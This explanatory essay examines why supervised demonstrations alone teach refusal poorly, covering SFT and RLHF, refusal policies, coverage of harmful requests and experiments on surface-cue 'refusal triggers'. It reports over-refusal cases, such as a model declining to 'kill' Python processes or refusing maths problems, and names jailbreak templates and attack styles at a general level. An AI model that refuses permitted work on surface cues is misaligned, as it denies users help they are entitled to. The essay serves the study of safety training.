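# Why refusing harmful requests is hard to learn from supervised demonstrations alone

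## Demonstrations, preference feedback and refusal policies

A chat model is a language model trained to answer requests in conversation. Developers also train these models to decline some requests, such as requests for help with fraud or violence, under a written policy. For this, developers mainly use two kinds of training data, demonstrations and preference feedback.

Suppose a user asks for a text message that looks as if it came from a bank, so that the user's grandmother will reply with her password. The *prompt* is the text the model has to answer, which includes this request and any earlier turns or system instructions. A *demonstration* pairs the prompt with one approved answer, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the developer trains the model to imitate that answer. For *preference feedback*, the model writes its own answers to the same prompt, perhaps a convincing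 message from the bank and a refusal. A person or a second model marks the refusal as better, and the record contains both answers and the mark.

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that a reviewer's preference mark means only that one answer beat the other under the reviewer's criteria, and that a third might have been better still. The mark can still convey information that a single demonstration cannot. If both answers refuse but one also lectures the user about elder abuse, a preference for the shorter answer shows that the lecture is a fault.

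### Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF

Developers use both kinds of data after *pretraining*, in which they train a model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, which could continue "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", as if the question were on an exam. A model may also learn things in pretraining that its developer does not want it to share. Early versions of GPT-4, before its release in 2023, would advise users on buying unlicensed guns and laundering money.

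*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is the next stage. The developer assembles a set of demonstrations and trains the pretrained model to raise the probability of each word in the approved answers. For a prompt $x$ and an approved answer made up of the words $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

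where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $p_\theta$ for the probability it gives to a word, given the prompt and the earlier words of the answer. Take an answer that consists only of "I can't help", and a model that gives these three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. Their product is 0.08, and the loss is minus its natural logarithm, about 2.5. If training lifts each probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.3.

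Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the loss for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has the same formula as the pretraining loss. The data are different, and the loss skips the words of the prompt, so the model learns to produce answers rather than to predict what users ask. To teach refusal, a developer mixes harmful prompts and their refusals into a larger set of ordinary prompts with helpful answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes the SFT loss as an average over such a mixture.

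This sum does not include the bank message. Training still makes the message less likely, because the probabilities of all possible next words add up to one, so raising the probability of "can't" lowers the total probability of the other words. But the loss has no term for how bad each alternative is. A usable scam message, a string of nonsense and a perfectly good refusal in slightly different words all count as text other than the approved answer. This is the limitation CSET describes when it says that developers cannot use standard SFT to train a model away from especially bad outputs.

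Another problem lies in the part of the formula after the vertical bar. During SFT, the earlier words always come from the approved answer, but in use the model produces them itself. If it opens with "Sure", the demonstration doesn't show what should follow. The essay *Why do we need RLHF?*, from a discussion site for AI alignment research, treats this mismatch, known as exposure bias, as one of the main reasons to look beyond SFT. It cites a classic result from imitation learning that a learner with an error rate of $\epsilon$ on its training data can, in the worst case, accumulate error in proportion to $T^2\epsilon$ over $T$ steps, while training on its own outputs with corrected labels reduces this to $T\epsilon$. The essay acknowledges that language models seem to drift less than robots do and may correct themselves.

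Developers can close part of the gap with SFT alone. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes Qi and colleagues' variant of SFT, in which the approved answer opens with a short agreeable phrase and then turns into a refusal. This trains the model to recover from a bad start, but the training covers only the bad starts that someone wrote into the examples.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses the model's own answers throughout, whereas in SFT, as Lambert writes, "the model never generates anything; it learns to imitate." In the form of RLHF that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022, the model first went through SFT on roughly 10,000 demonstrations. OpenAI then collected preference feedback on answers to about 33,000 prompts and used it to train a *reward model*, which scores answers. Finally, the chat model answered some 31,000 prompts, the reward model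 scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Data that the model writes in its current state is called *on-policy*, though practitioners often use the term for answers from a slightly earlier version as well.

Current practice is more complicated than this sequence suggests. A second model, following written instructions, now often makes the judgments that people made in 2022. Some methods, the best known being direct preference optimization, drop the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 that add large amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, or train several specialist models and combine them into one. Demonstrations and preference feedback are still distinct sources of information within these recipes, and the information in each is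 what matters for refusal.

In an OpenAI experiment described in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), annotators produced both demonstrations and preference ratings for safety training. For each prompt, an annotator sampled four answers from a model and rated them from 1 to 7. If the model should refuse the request, a perfect refusal earned 7, a long-winded one less, and an answer with forbidden content 1. The annotator also supplied an ideal answer by copying one of the samples or writing a new one. The ratings were used to train the reward model, and the ideal answers were used for supervised fine-tuning. This safety data made up about 3% of the demonstrations and 1% of the reward model's data.

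NVIDIA built its comparisons with less human labour. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on one of the company's open models, describes pairs for harmful prompts in which a safe answer is preferred to an unsafe one, and pairs for harmless prompts in which a helpful answer is preferred to a refusal. The developers used prompt templates that get round a model's safeguards to elicit unsafe answers, and refusal templates to elicit needless refusals. They obtained other unsafe answers by prompting the model directly and picking out the harmful results with a classifier. The pairs show the reward model bad answers, but the model that produced those answers may not give the templated ones without a template.

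### What makes a request one to refuse

Any competent reader can tell that the request for a bank message is a request for a bank message. Whether a model should write it is a different sort of question, and the developer answers it by decision. Mu and colleagues divide that decision between two sets of rules. A *content policy* defines which requests count as unsafe. A *behaviour policy* defines how the model should answer each kind of request. (In reinforcement learning the word "policy" also denotes the model itself; here it always means written rules.)

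Their behaviour policy has three types of response. In a *hard refusal*, the model briefly apologises, says it cannot help, and stops. A *soft refusal* is more specialised. When a person asks about methods of self-harm, the model should respond with sympathy, acknowledge the person's emotional state, and still decline to give the information. When the model *complies*, it does what the user asked as helpfully as possible. The simplified policy that Mu and colleagues used for their experiments assigned these types as follows.

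| Content area | Comply | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal advice | Classifying text, news reports, historical summaries | Hard refusal of advice or instructions for wrongdoing |
| Hate speech | Classifying text, summaries of historical events | Hard refusal of hateful content |
| Erotic content | Classification, translation, educational material | Hard refusal of illegal sexual content |
| Self-harm | Neutral or recovery-related content, fiction about other people | Soft refusal where the user expresses intent or asks for instructions or encouragement |

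Each row has the same subject on both sides. A request to label a threatening letter as threatening may share most of its vocabulary with a request to write one, but the policy requires opposite responses. Another developer could draw the rows differently without misunderstanding the language. In its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) directs the model to follow instructions except in specific categories that call for refusal or an alternative it terms "safe completion". Developers also change their own policies. Lambert reports that the industry has settled over time on a narrower set of harms than the early chat models refused, so a demonstration written under the old rules may be wrong under the new ones.

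OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that even a very capable model could not work all this out unaided. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success has objective criteria, but what counts as "helpful and safe" depends on value judgements about which people disagree. A model given only that phrase would settle those disagreements itself, with no text for anyone to dispute. This argument seems right. It establishes that somebody has to choose where the line is, but leaves open how much of the line a model could then infer from examples.

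### Unsafe compliance and over-refusal

A model can depart from its refusal policy in two ways. *Unsafe compliance* is giving help that the policy forbids, as when the model writes the message to the grandmother. *Over-refusal* is declining a request that the policy allows, as when a user asks how to teach a grandmother to recognise such messages and the model reacts only to the words "bank" and "password". Lambert recalls that in 2023 Anthropic's Claude 2.1, asked how to kill all the Python processes on a server, apologised and declined to recommend harming processes, although "kill" is the ordinary term for stopping a program. Such refusals have since become less common. Lambert cautions against blaming them on the training method alone, since the developer's data guidelines and the system instructions also affect the balance between the two errors.

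Measuring only one of these errors is of little use, because a model can avoid unsafe compliance by refusing everything, or over-refusal by refusing nothing. Mu and colleagues therefore report both the share of answers free of forbidden content and the share of permissible requests that the model does not refuse.

The SFT loss involves the same tension between safety and usefulness. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* gives the loss as a weighted sum, with weight $\alpha$ on refusals of harmful prompts and $1-\alpha$ on answers to harmless ones. Raising $\alpha$ puts more emphasis on safety but may make the model less useful. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) instead optimises helpfulness subject to a safety constraint, but still needs a separate constraint against refusing safe prompts. Both formulas require examples of harmful and harmless prompts.

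### Coverage of prompts and coverage of responses

Training data can also be incomplete in two ways. *Prompt coverage* is how fully the training prompts represent the requests the model receives in use. A training set that includes the bank message may lack the same fraud written as a parcel notice, in Welsh, or as screenplay dialogue. *Response coverage* is how fully the training data represents the answers the model might give to a single prompt. For the bank message, those answers include a curt refusal, a lecture, a half-finished draft with a warning attached, and the complete scam.

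A demonstration gives one response to a prompt, while a comparison gives at least two. In RLHF, the model may write many answers to a prompt, each of which receives a score. Feedback therefore almost automatically covers more responses, but it covers more prompts only if someone also collects new ones. *Nemotron 3 Nano* drew its safety comparisons from the same underlying datasets as its safety demonstrations, so the range of requests stayed much the same while the range of answers grew.

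### The common claim

Introductory accounts of RLHF often do not distinguish between these two kinds of coverage. DevPath's *Model Alignment*, a lesson that prepares engineers for job interviews, makes a strong version of the argument: teaching a model to be helpful and harmless by SFT alone would require a dataset with "every possible tricky user request" and the correct response to each, which is infeasible. It says preference feedback removes that need because people judge the model's outputs and favour those that follow the policy. *What is supervised fine-tuning?*, from the AI safety course provider BlueDot Impact, makes a milder case. It says that demonstrations can include polite refusals, but that collecting examples of every desired behaviour is extremely time-consuming and expensive, and that RLHF shows a model what to avoid as well as what to do.

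The strong form makes two assertions, and one can be false while the other is true. The assertion about demonstrations, taken literally, implies that a fine-tuned model refuses only the requests that were refused in its training data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites 2023 work by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusals making up about 5% of the training set were often sufficient to produce safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. No such training set includes every tricky request, so the model must be generalising to some extent, although the 95% figure depends heavily on how closely the test prompts resemble the training prompts.

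Preference feedback also covers only prompts that somebody has already gathered. When a reward model scores answers to other prompts, it extrapolates from the answers reviewers have judged. OpenAI, which uses both demonstrations and preference feedback, writes of its models that "no training process can cover everything".

Experiments can test both claims. The claim about demonstrations depends on how far refusals generalize beyond the requests in the training set, and the claim about feedback depends on whether judgements of a model's answers carry over to requests that no reviewer saw.

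## Why a demonstration set leaves out most kinds of harmful request

Someone has to find or invent every prompt in a demonstration set, and the gaps in the set depend on how they do it. The best-documented case is Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023 with a long account of their training. Developers have since changed parts of the process, mainly by having language models do much of the writing.

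### How annotators wrote safety demonstrations for Llama 2

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme that classified prompts by topic and style. Each topic, or *risk category*, belonged to one of three broad groups: illicit and criminal activities, such as theft and human trafficking; hateful and harmful activities, such as defamation and self-harm; and unqualified advice on medicine, money or law. The style, or *attack vector*, was a way of asking that might get a harmful response from the model. Annotators could claim authority, build the request on a false premise, misspell words, use a metaphor, set up a role play or write in a language other than English.

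Under this scheme, an annotator wrote a prompt that seemed likely to draw an unsafe answer, then wrote a safe answer to it. For example, if the topic was fraud and the style was a claim of authority, the annotator might pose as a bank's security officer and ask for the message to the grandmother. Meta's guidelines called for an answer that addressed any immediate danger, explained the risks to the user and added further information where possible.

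Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540, of which only a few thousand concerned safety. Touvron and colleagues give two reasons for stopping so early. A small set of carefully written examples had worked better than millions of examples from other organisations, and the model's own safe answers were soon more detailed than those of the average annotator. Meta therefore moved its annotators to comparing answers. Both reasons concern the quality of the answers and don't imply that the annotators had run out of harmful requests to write. Touvron and colleagues call safety "inherently a long-tail problem", meaning that the difficulty lies in rare, very specific cases.

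### What an open recipe uses now

Few developers publish their full training data, but the Allen Institute for AI does. Its technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the source of every group of prompts for two models. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. The safety prompts for both models came from the same three public datasets.

| Prompts used for SFT | Olmo 3 Think (7B) | Olmo 3 Instruct |
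|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 10,227 | 10,957 |
| WildGuardMix | 38,315 | 49,373 |
| WildJailbreak | 41,100 | 49,965 |
| All safety prompts | 89,642 | 110,295 |
| All prompts | 2,268,468 | 2,152,112 |
| Safety share | 4.0% | 5.1% |

These totals are more than ten times Llama 2's few thousand. Developers can reach them because language models now write the answers and many of the prompts. For Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 wrote every safety answer. *WildGuard* (2024), which introduced one of the three datasets, describes a training set of 86,759 items that combines model-written prompts with real conversations and older examples written by human annotators.

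Coverage grew less than the number of examples, however. The *WildGuard* items include harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, so a good part of the "safety" total teaches the model when to comply. The safety prompts for Olmo 3 Think came from Tülu 3, the institute's recipe of the year before, and only the answers were new. Any kind of request missing from the 2024 collection was therefore still missing in 2025.

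### How rare harmful requests are in real use

Developers could instead take prompts from real conversations, but Meta chose not to use any of its users' data. A developer that does use such data has to search through a lot of it to find harmful requests, because most people don't ask chatbots for anything harmful.

*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had made public between April 2023 and October 2025. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 2.9% of the users' messages as unsafe, with rates ranging from 1.3% on the search service Perplexity to 4.0% on xAI's Grok. Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, flagged 4.1% of the users' messages in the languages it supports. The paper also quotes rates from OpenAI's classifier for two older public collections, 3.08% for LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.05% for WildChat, whose users agreed to share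 their ChatGPT conversations in return for free access.

These figures only approximate the rate of requests that a model should refuse. A classifier of this type reacts mostly to wording, so it may miss a polite request for the bank message and flag a request for homework help that contains a swear word. People also choose which conversations to make public, and those who ask for help with fraud probably choose differently from those who ask for recipes.

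Refusal rates give another rough measure of how common harmful requests are. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that three open-weight models refused 2.3%, 2.7% and 4.3% of 100,000 English prompts sampled from WildChat, as judged by a language model. These figures show how often current models decline ordinary traffic, but they are only weak evidence of how much of it is harmful, because the version of WildChat used leaves out toxic prompts and some of the refusals may have been mistakes.

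The rates are far lower for particular subjects. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI judged the messages against written guides that it had reviewed with clinicians. Most of these messages don't call for a refusal, but they include the self-harm prompts that need a soft one. Still, about 0.15% of weekly users had a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is roughly a million people, based on the 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had by mid-2025.

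Rates also depend on the product. In a study of emotional relationships between people and chatbots, *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), 26.78% of dialogues contained something that OpenAI's classifier scored above 0.5 for harm. That counts whole dialogues, and the chatbots' words as well as the users', so it would exceed a rate per message even if the users were the same. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examines 50,041 public conversations on the social network X in which users asked Grok for an image. In 1,526 of them, about 3%, the result was a sexualised or intimate image of someone without their consent, as established by automatic flagging and then human review. Requests that Grok turned down are not in the count, so the share of users who asked must be higher. (In 57 cases the users presented themselves as the person in the picture, and may have consented.)

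Some published figures cannot be turned into a rate. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, but does not give a number of requests. The company also bans accounts for reasons such as using its models from an unsupported region.

A reasonable guess for general chat is that a classifier would flag a few messages in a hundred for any kind of harm, and a few in ten thousand for a single sensitive subject. If 3% of messages are harmful, a developer must search 100,000 to find 3,000 harmful ones. If the rate is 0.05%, the developer must search six million, and a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of the other messages would add about 60,000 false alarms to the 3,000. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy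 people than sick ones. It is cheaper to have annotators or models invent the prompts.

### Counting the kinds

How much an invented set leaves out can be worked through with made-up but plausible numbers. Suppose harmful requests cover 20 topics, and that people phrase them in 10 styles and 30 languages. Suppose also that they make them in 5 settings, such as a single message, a long conversation or an uploaded document. Each combination is one kind of request, and there are

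$$20 \times 10 \times 30 \times 5 = 30{,}000$$

of them. A set of 3,000 demonstrations can then include at most a tenth of the kinds, and reaches a tenth only if no two demonstrations are of the same kind. If the annotators picked combinations at random they would repeat themselves now and then, and end up with about 2,855. One more distinction with two values, say whether the user is an adult or a child, doubles the total to 60,000 and halves the share.

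How many kinds of harmful request a demonstration set leaves out depends heavily on how finely one divides requests. The Llama 2 paper names ten example topics and six styles of asking, which make 60 combinations, so 3,000 demonstrations could cover every combination with 50 examples each. But Meta's scheme treats "non-English languages" as a single style alongside metaphor and role play, so it has no separate category for a metaphor in Welsh, or for a role play in Tamil that begins on the twentieth message.

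The setting of a request is easy to overlook when building a demonstration set. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) argues that most safety training uses short, single prompts, whereas in reported cases of real harm the harmful answer is rarely the first one. The user persists, rephrases, adds context, shows more distress or claims expertise, and the model refuses less consistently. A demonstration set could cover every topic in every language and still contain no examples of such a conversation.

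### The chance that the next request is of an unseen kind

Counting kinds treats them all as equally important, although some are thousands of times more common than others. A set that lacks nine tenths of the kinds might still contain the ones that most people use. A developer would rather know how likely it is that the next harmful request will be of a kind the set doesn't contain, and there is a simple way to estimate this from the set itself. Alan Turing devised it during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is

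$$P(\text{next request is of an unseen kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts in the sample and $N_1$ is the number of kinds that appear in it exactly once.

To see why it works, take one prompt out of the sample and pretend that it has only just arrived. Its kind will be absent from the remaining $N-1$ prompts only if it was the sole example of that kind. Do the same with every prompt in turn, and the "new" prompt will be of an unseen kind $N_1$ times out of $N$. More formally, if a request has probability $p_k$ of being of kind $k$, the average value of $N_1/N$ over many samples is

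$$\sum_k p_k (1-p_k)^{N-1}$$

In this sum, $p_k$ is the chance that a new request is of kind $k$, and $(1-p_k)^{N-1}$ is the chance that none of the $N-1$ earlier requests was of that kind. The sum is therefore the chance that a new request is of a kind not found among the $N-1$ before it. When $N$ is large, using $N$ earlier requests instead of $N-1$ changes this chance very little.

Suppose 900 kinds appear exactly once among 3,000 prompts. The estimated share of new requests whose kind is missing from the set is then 900/3,000, or 30%. The other 2,100 prompts belong to kinds that appear at least twice, so they cover at most 1,050 kinds, and the whole set covers at most 1,950. If there are 30,000 kinds in total, the set includes at most 6.5% of them, even though about 70% of new requests will be of a kind it includes.

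A 30% chance that a request is of an unseen kind is still high when people can try again. If they make five independent requests, the chance that at least one is of an unseen kind is $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 83%.

### Why invented prompts and persistent users break the estimate

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that new requests are drawn independently from the same source as the sample. Safety demonstrations seldom meet this condition. If annotators invented the prompts, the 30% is the chance that the *annotators'* next prompt will be of a new kind, and it may be too high or too low for users. Annotators told to vary their prompts will produce many one-off kinds, which raises the estimate. They will also miss requests that users make every day, and the sample contains no trace of those.

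Invented prompts tend to differ from real ones in style, too. An example prompt in the Llama 2 paper asks outright for "a scam email", but someone planning a scam has no need to call it one. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), which studies small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, describes an attempt to correct for this. The researchers collected 183,660 distinct requests from 31 public sources of test prompts and had Anthropic's Claude use them as starting points for pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. They told Claude to write each request as a real person would type it and to "never announce the crime", and they rejected any harmful version that contained a word such as "illegal", "scam" or "untraceable". These rules suggest that the public prompts did not already sound like real users.

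The rewritten prompts used some words unevenly between the harmful and harmless halves of each pair. By the end, 13,896 more pairs had "never" in only the harmful half than in only the harmless half, and 14,815 more had "own" in only the harmless half than in only the harmful half. Having a model invent prompts instead of people changes the source of the sample, but the sample still differs from what users send.

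Logs of real conversations would solve this problem, but some users would still adapt to refusals. They reword a refused request, translate it or spread it over several messages until they get an answer. Each new request depends on what the model has just refused, so it is far from a random draw. Even if the estimate for ordinary traffic were 1%, someone deliberately searching for the gaps would find them much more often than that.

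### A small share of the training signal

Harmful requests are a small part of what a chat model has to deal with, so safety examples are a small part of its training data. They made up about 3% of the demonstrations in the experiment by Mu and colleagues, and they make up 4% to 5% of the two Olmo 3 mixtures. Their share of the loss can be smaller still, because SFT adds up the loss word by word and hard refusals are short. If every word has equal weight, and refusals average 20 words and other answers 300, refusals that make up 3% of the examples supply about 0.2% of the words.

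Even such a small share can have a large effect. When Mu and colleagues first trained a reward model with human safety data, that data made up only 1% of the comparisons, but among its examples of refusals, highly rated ones outnumbered low-rated ones three to one. The chat model trained against this reward model refused every permissible request in the test set, and the researchers had to add examples of bad refusals and start again. They were using preference feedback rather than demonstrations, but Bianchi and colleagues needed only a small share of refusals in SFT, which suggests that a small share can have a large effect there too.

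A developer can strengthen the signal by raising the share of safety data, which usually makes the model refuse more of what it should. Touvron and colleagues kept about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and increased the safety data in steps from zero to about 100,000 samples. The average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed level, though both scores came from Meta's own reward models. Needless refusals also rose. They stayed at about 0.05% on ordinary prompts but were much more common on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen for their alarming wording, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. Mu and colleagues found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning, where more safety prompts improved safety and slightly increased needless refusals.

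Adding safety examples can weaken a model's other abilities. In a test for Olmo 3 Instruct, the developers added up to 100,000 safety examples to a base mixture of 100,000 others, and the score on a coding benchmark fell from 23.2 to 14.0. The average over eight benchmarks fell only from 29.0 to 27.0, and in the equivalent test for Olmo 3 Think the average rose slightly. Any loss is presumably much smaller when safety examples make up only 4% or 5% of the mixture.

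Raising the share of safety demonstrations does not by itself cover more kinds of harmful request. Suppose a developer has 3,000 safety demonstrations in a set of 100,000 and uses each of them ten times. The share rises from 3% to about 24%, but the number of kinds of request stays the same. (The Good-Turing estimate would fall to zero because every kind would now appear at least ten times, but the estimate assumes independent draws, and copies are not independent.) Repetition can even strengthen a false lesson. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which builds on Olmo 3's training data for safety training in many languages, notes that its safety examples paired short requests beginning with words like "Write" or "Explain" almost exclusively with refusals. Extra copies could not have fixed this. The remedy was to have a model turn short prompts from *WildGuard*'s data into harmless requests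 of the same form.

### Whether every kind needs its own demonstration

A kind of request missing from the data matters only if the model's refusals don't generalize to it, and they may generalize to most of the missing kinds. A person drew up the 30,000 kinds in the example, and a model may not treat them as separate. If training on the bank message in English also leads a model to refuse the parcel notice in Welsh, nobody has to write a demonstration for the parcel notice. Early on, Touvron and colleagues saw signs that Llama 2 was generalizing from the safe demonstrations, which helped persuade them that a few thousand were enough.

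## What a model does with a request its training examples did not cover

Suppose a demonstration set includes a refusal of the English message from the bank, and a user then asks for the parcel notice in Welsh. The model may apply the rule the developer intended and refuse because the request is for help with fraud. It may instead follow a surface cue, a feature of wording or format that happened to accompany refusals in training, and refuse only if the Welsh request shares it. Or the fine-tuning may barely affect such requests, in which case the model falls back on its *pretraining prior*, the behaviour it tends towards from its original training on general text.

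The same model can do all of these on different requests, and a single answer rarely shows which one it did. A model that refuses the parcel notice may be responding to the fraud, or only to the word "urgent".

### Why one set of demonstrations fits several rules

Demonstrations leave the outcome open because different rules can fit them equally well. A toy model with made-up numbers shows how. Let $h$ be 1 if a request is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let $w$ be 1 if it has the wording typical of the harmful prompts in the training set. Suppose the model refuses with probability

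$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = a\,h + b\,w - 3$$

where training sets the weights $a$ and $b$. If every harmful prompt in the set has the typical wording and no harmless prompt does, $h$ and $w$ are always equal, and only the sum $a+b$ affects the loss. Any two weights that add up to 6 give a 95% chance of refusing the harmful prompts and a 5% chance of refusing the harmless ones. On new requests they give very different results.

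| Request | $a=6$, $b=0$ | $a=3$, $b=3$ | $a=0$, $b=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, typical wording (in training) | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Harmless, ordinary wording (in training) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Harmful, unusual wording (new) | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Harmless, alarming wording (new) | 5% | 50% | 95% |

The first column of weights represents the intended rule. The last represents a rule based purely on a surface cue, which causes both unsafe compliance and over-refusal. More examples of the same two kinds would not distinguish the two rules, but an example from either of the last two rows would, because the rules disagree on both.

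A third possibility is that training changes the score only for requests in the same format as the training examples. If every demonstration is a short chat, the score of a request in another format may stay close to what it was after pretraining.

### Extending the intended rule

Meta's developers saw signs of generalisation in Llama 2, mostly in the quality of its safe answers, but without a controlled comparison. These signs don't show how far the model's refusals extended beyond the topics and styles in the annotators' examples.

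A more demanding test removes the prompts from the training data altogether. An, Kim and Kim (2024) did this in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* and called it response tuning. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on answers alone, each preceded only by the marker that opens the assistant's turn. For the refusal tests, they mixed up to 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary answers. They then compared how these models and models trained on the same answers with the prompts attached responded to harmful requests from four public test sets. Another language model, which had matched the known labels on 98% of 120 trial cases, classified which replies were refusals.

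The table gives the results for ordinary answers from LIMA, a small, carefully chosen collection.

| Model | Harmful requests refused: answers only, no refusals added | Answers only, 500 refusals | With prompts, 500 refusals | Harmless requests refused: answers only / with prompts (500 refusals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 85% | 77% | 29% / 13% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24% | 72% | 80% | 20% / 16% |
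| Mistral-7B | 24% | 41% | 69% | 4% / 9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24% | 35% | 69% | 18% / 14% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B refused most harmful requests although their training examples contained none. The models still answered most of the harmless requests in the last column, which used similar words to harmful ones, so they were not refusing everything. The effect was much weaker in the other two models, and it was unstable. Mistral-7B refused 60% of harmful requests after training on 100 refusals but only 41% after 500. Llama-3.1-8B refused 85% when the ordinary answers came from LIMA and 62% when they came from Alpaca, a larger set written by GPT-4.

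For this experiment, An and colleagues also chose refusals that named the safety policy behind them. A refusal that explains that impersonating a bank is fraud describes the missing prompt fairly well, so the models had some information about which requests to refuse, more than a bare "I can't help with that" would have given them. The experiment therefore shows that a model can apply a stated condition to a request it has not seen, but not that it could have worked out the condition from stock apologies.

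For a model to refuse a harmful request that its training examples did not cover, pretraining must already have taught it several things. The model must recognize what the user is asking for, however the request is worded. It must also group similar requests together, so that a fake parcel notice and a fake bank message both count as attempts to deceive someone for money. And it needs some familiarity with exchanges in which one person asks for something and another declines and says why. An and colleagues suggest that models learn such patterns from ordinary web text, such as question-and-answer threads on Stack Exchange. Fine-tuning then makes refusals of a certain form likely at the start of the assistant's turn, and the model's existing understanding of the prompt determines when a refusal fits.

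If this account is right, a pretrained model should distinguish harmful from harmless requests before anyone trains it to refuse. Weng, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* on 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Each pair consisted of a pretrained model and the chat model its developer made from it. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes already worked on the pretrained models and did not work systematically better on the chat models.

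The chat models differed in what they did with the information. Weng and colleagues measured how strongly a model's internal state favours refusing with a score equivalent to

$$\log \frac{P(\text{words that begin a refusal})}{P(\text{words that begin a compliant answer})}$$

and calculated it at each step inside the network, as if that step were the last. A language model of this type has a stack of layers, and each layer makes two changes to a running internal state. An attention module brings in information from earlier words, and a module called an MLP then processes the result. In the chat models the MLP modules raised the refusal score for harmful prompts more than for harmless ones, and this effect was stronger after post-training in all 18 pairs. It also moved towards the output. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the positive effect in the pretrained models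 and 64% in the chat models.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so finding harmfulness with a probe doesn't prove that refusals depend on it. Weng and colleagues also intervened on the model directly. Altering the attention modules' contribution shifted the refusal score, and resetting the later MLP contributions to their original values removed much of that shift. This is evidence that the attention modules affect refusal partly through the later MLPs, at least on the prompts the researchers used.

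### Following a surface cue

Harmful prompts are mostly made of harmless words. "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?" contains a request for something dishonest, a polite opening and a mention of making a video. A model that learns to refuse this prompt may associate refusal with any of these features. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* calls the harmless part left after removing the harmful intent a *refusal trigger*.

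To test whether models learn such triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt to remove the harm, changing nothing else. A request about stealing documents from an office filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. A version of Llama 3 whose makers had removed most of its refusals refused 3.6% of these harmless prompts. After SFT on refusals alone, it refused all of them. It still refused 71% when the training also included ordinary prompts with helpful answers, which carried 80% of the weight in the loss.

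The researchers then moved the prompts further from the originals in steps, first changing the phrasing and later dropping details such as the filing cabinet. With the ordinary prompts in the mixture, refusals fell from 71% to 45% by the last step. The decline supports the idea that resemblance to the training prompts drives these refusals. But 45% is still high for prompts that keep only the general subject, which suggests that the model had linked refusal to topics as well as to particular words.

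This finding suggests training on harmless prompts that share the triggers as a remedy. The researchers made 248 such prompts and compared training on them with training on about 22,000 general prompts from Alpaca.

| Llama 3 with refusals removed | Before SFT | SFT with 22,000 general prompts | SFT with 248 matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
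| Maths problems refused (GSM-8k) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database tasks refused (SQL-1k) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmless but alarming requests refused (OR-Bench, hard set) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

Training on a small set of examples of cases where the rules disagree reduced over-refusal far more than training on a set about 90 times as large that left those cases out. It also led the model to comply with some unsafe requests, and refusals of harmless requests stayed well above their level before training. The researchers counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, so a reply that neither apologised nor helped would have counted as an answer.

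The trigger explanation doesn't fit every result in the table. Primary-school maths problems share little with requests for help with crime, yet the model trained on general prompts refused almost all of them. The researchers point out that database commands include words such as "drop" and "inject", which sound dangerous in other contexts, but this can't explain why the model refused maths problems. The training seems instead to have pushed the model towards refusing nearly anything. A version of Qwen2.5 refused 30% of the maths problems after the same training, so the extent of over-refusal depends on the model.

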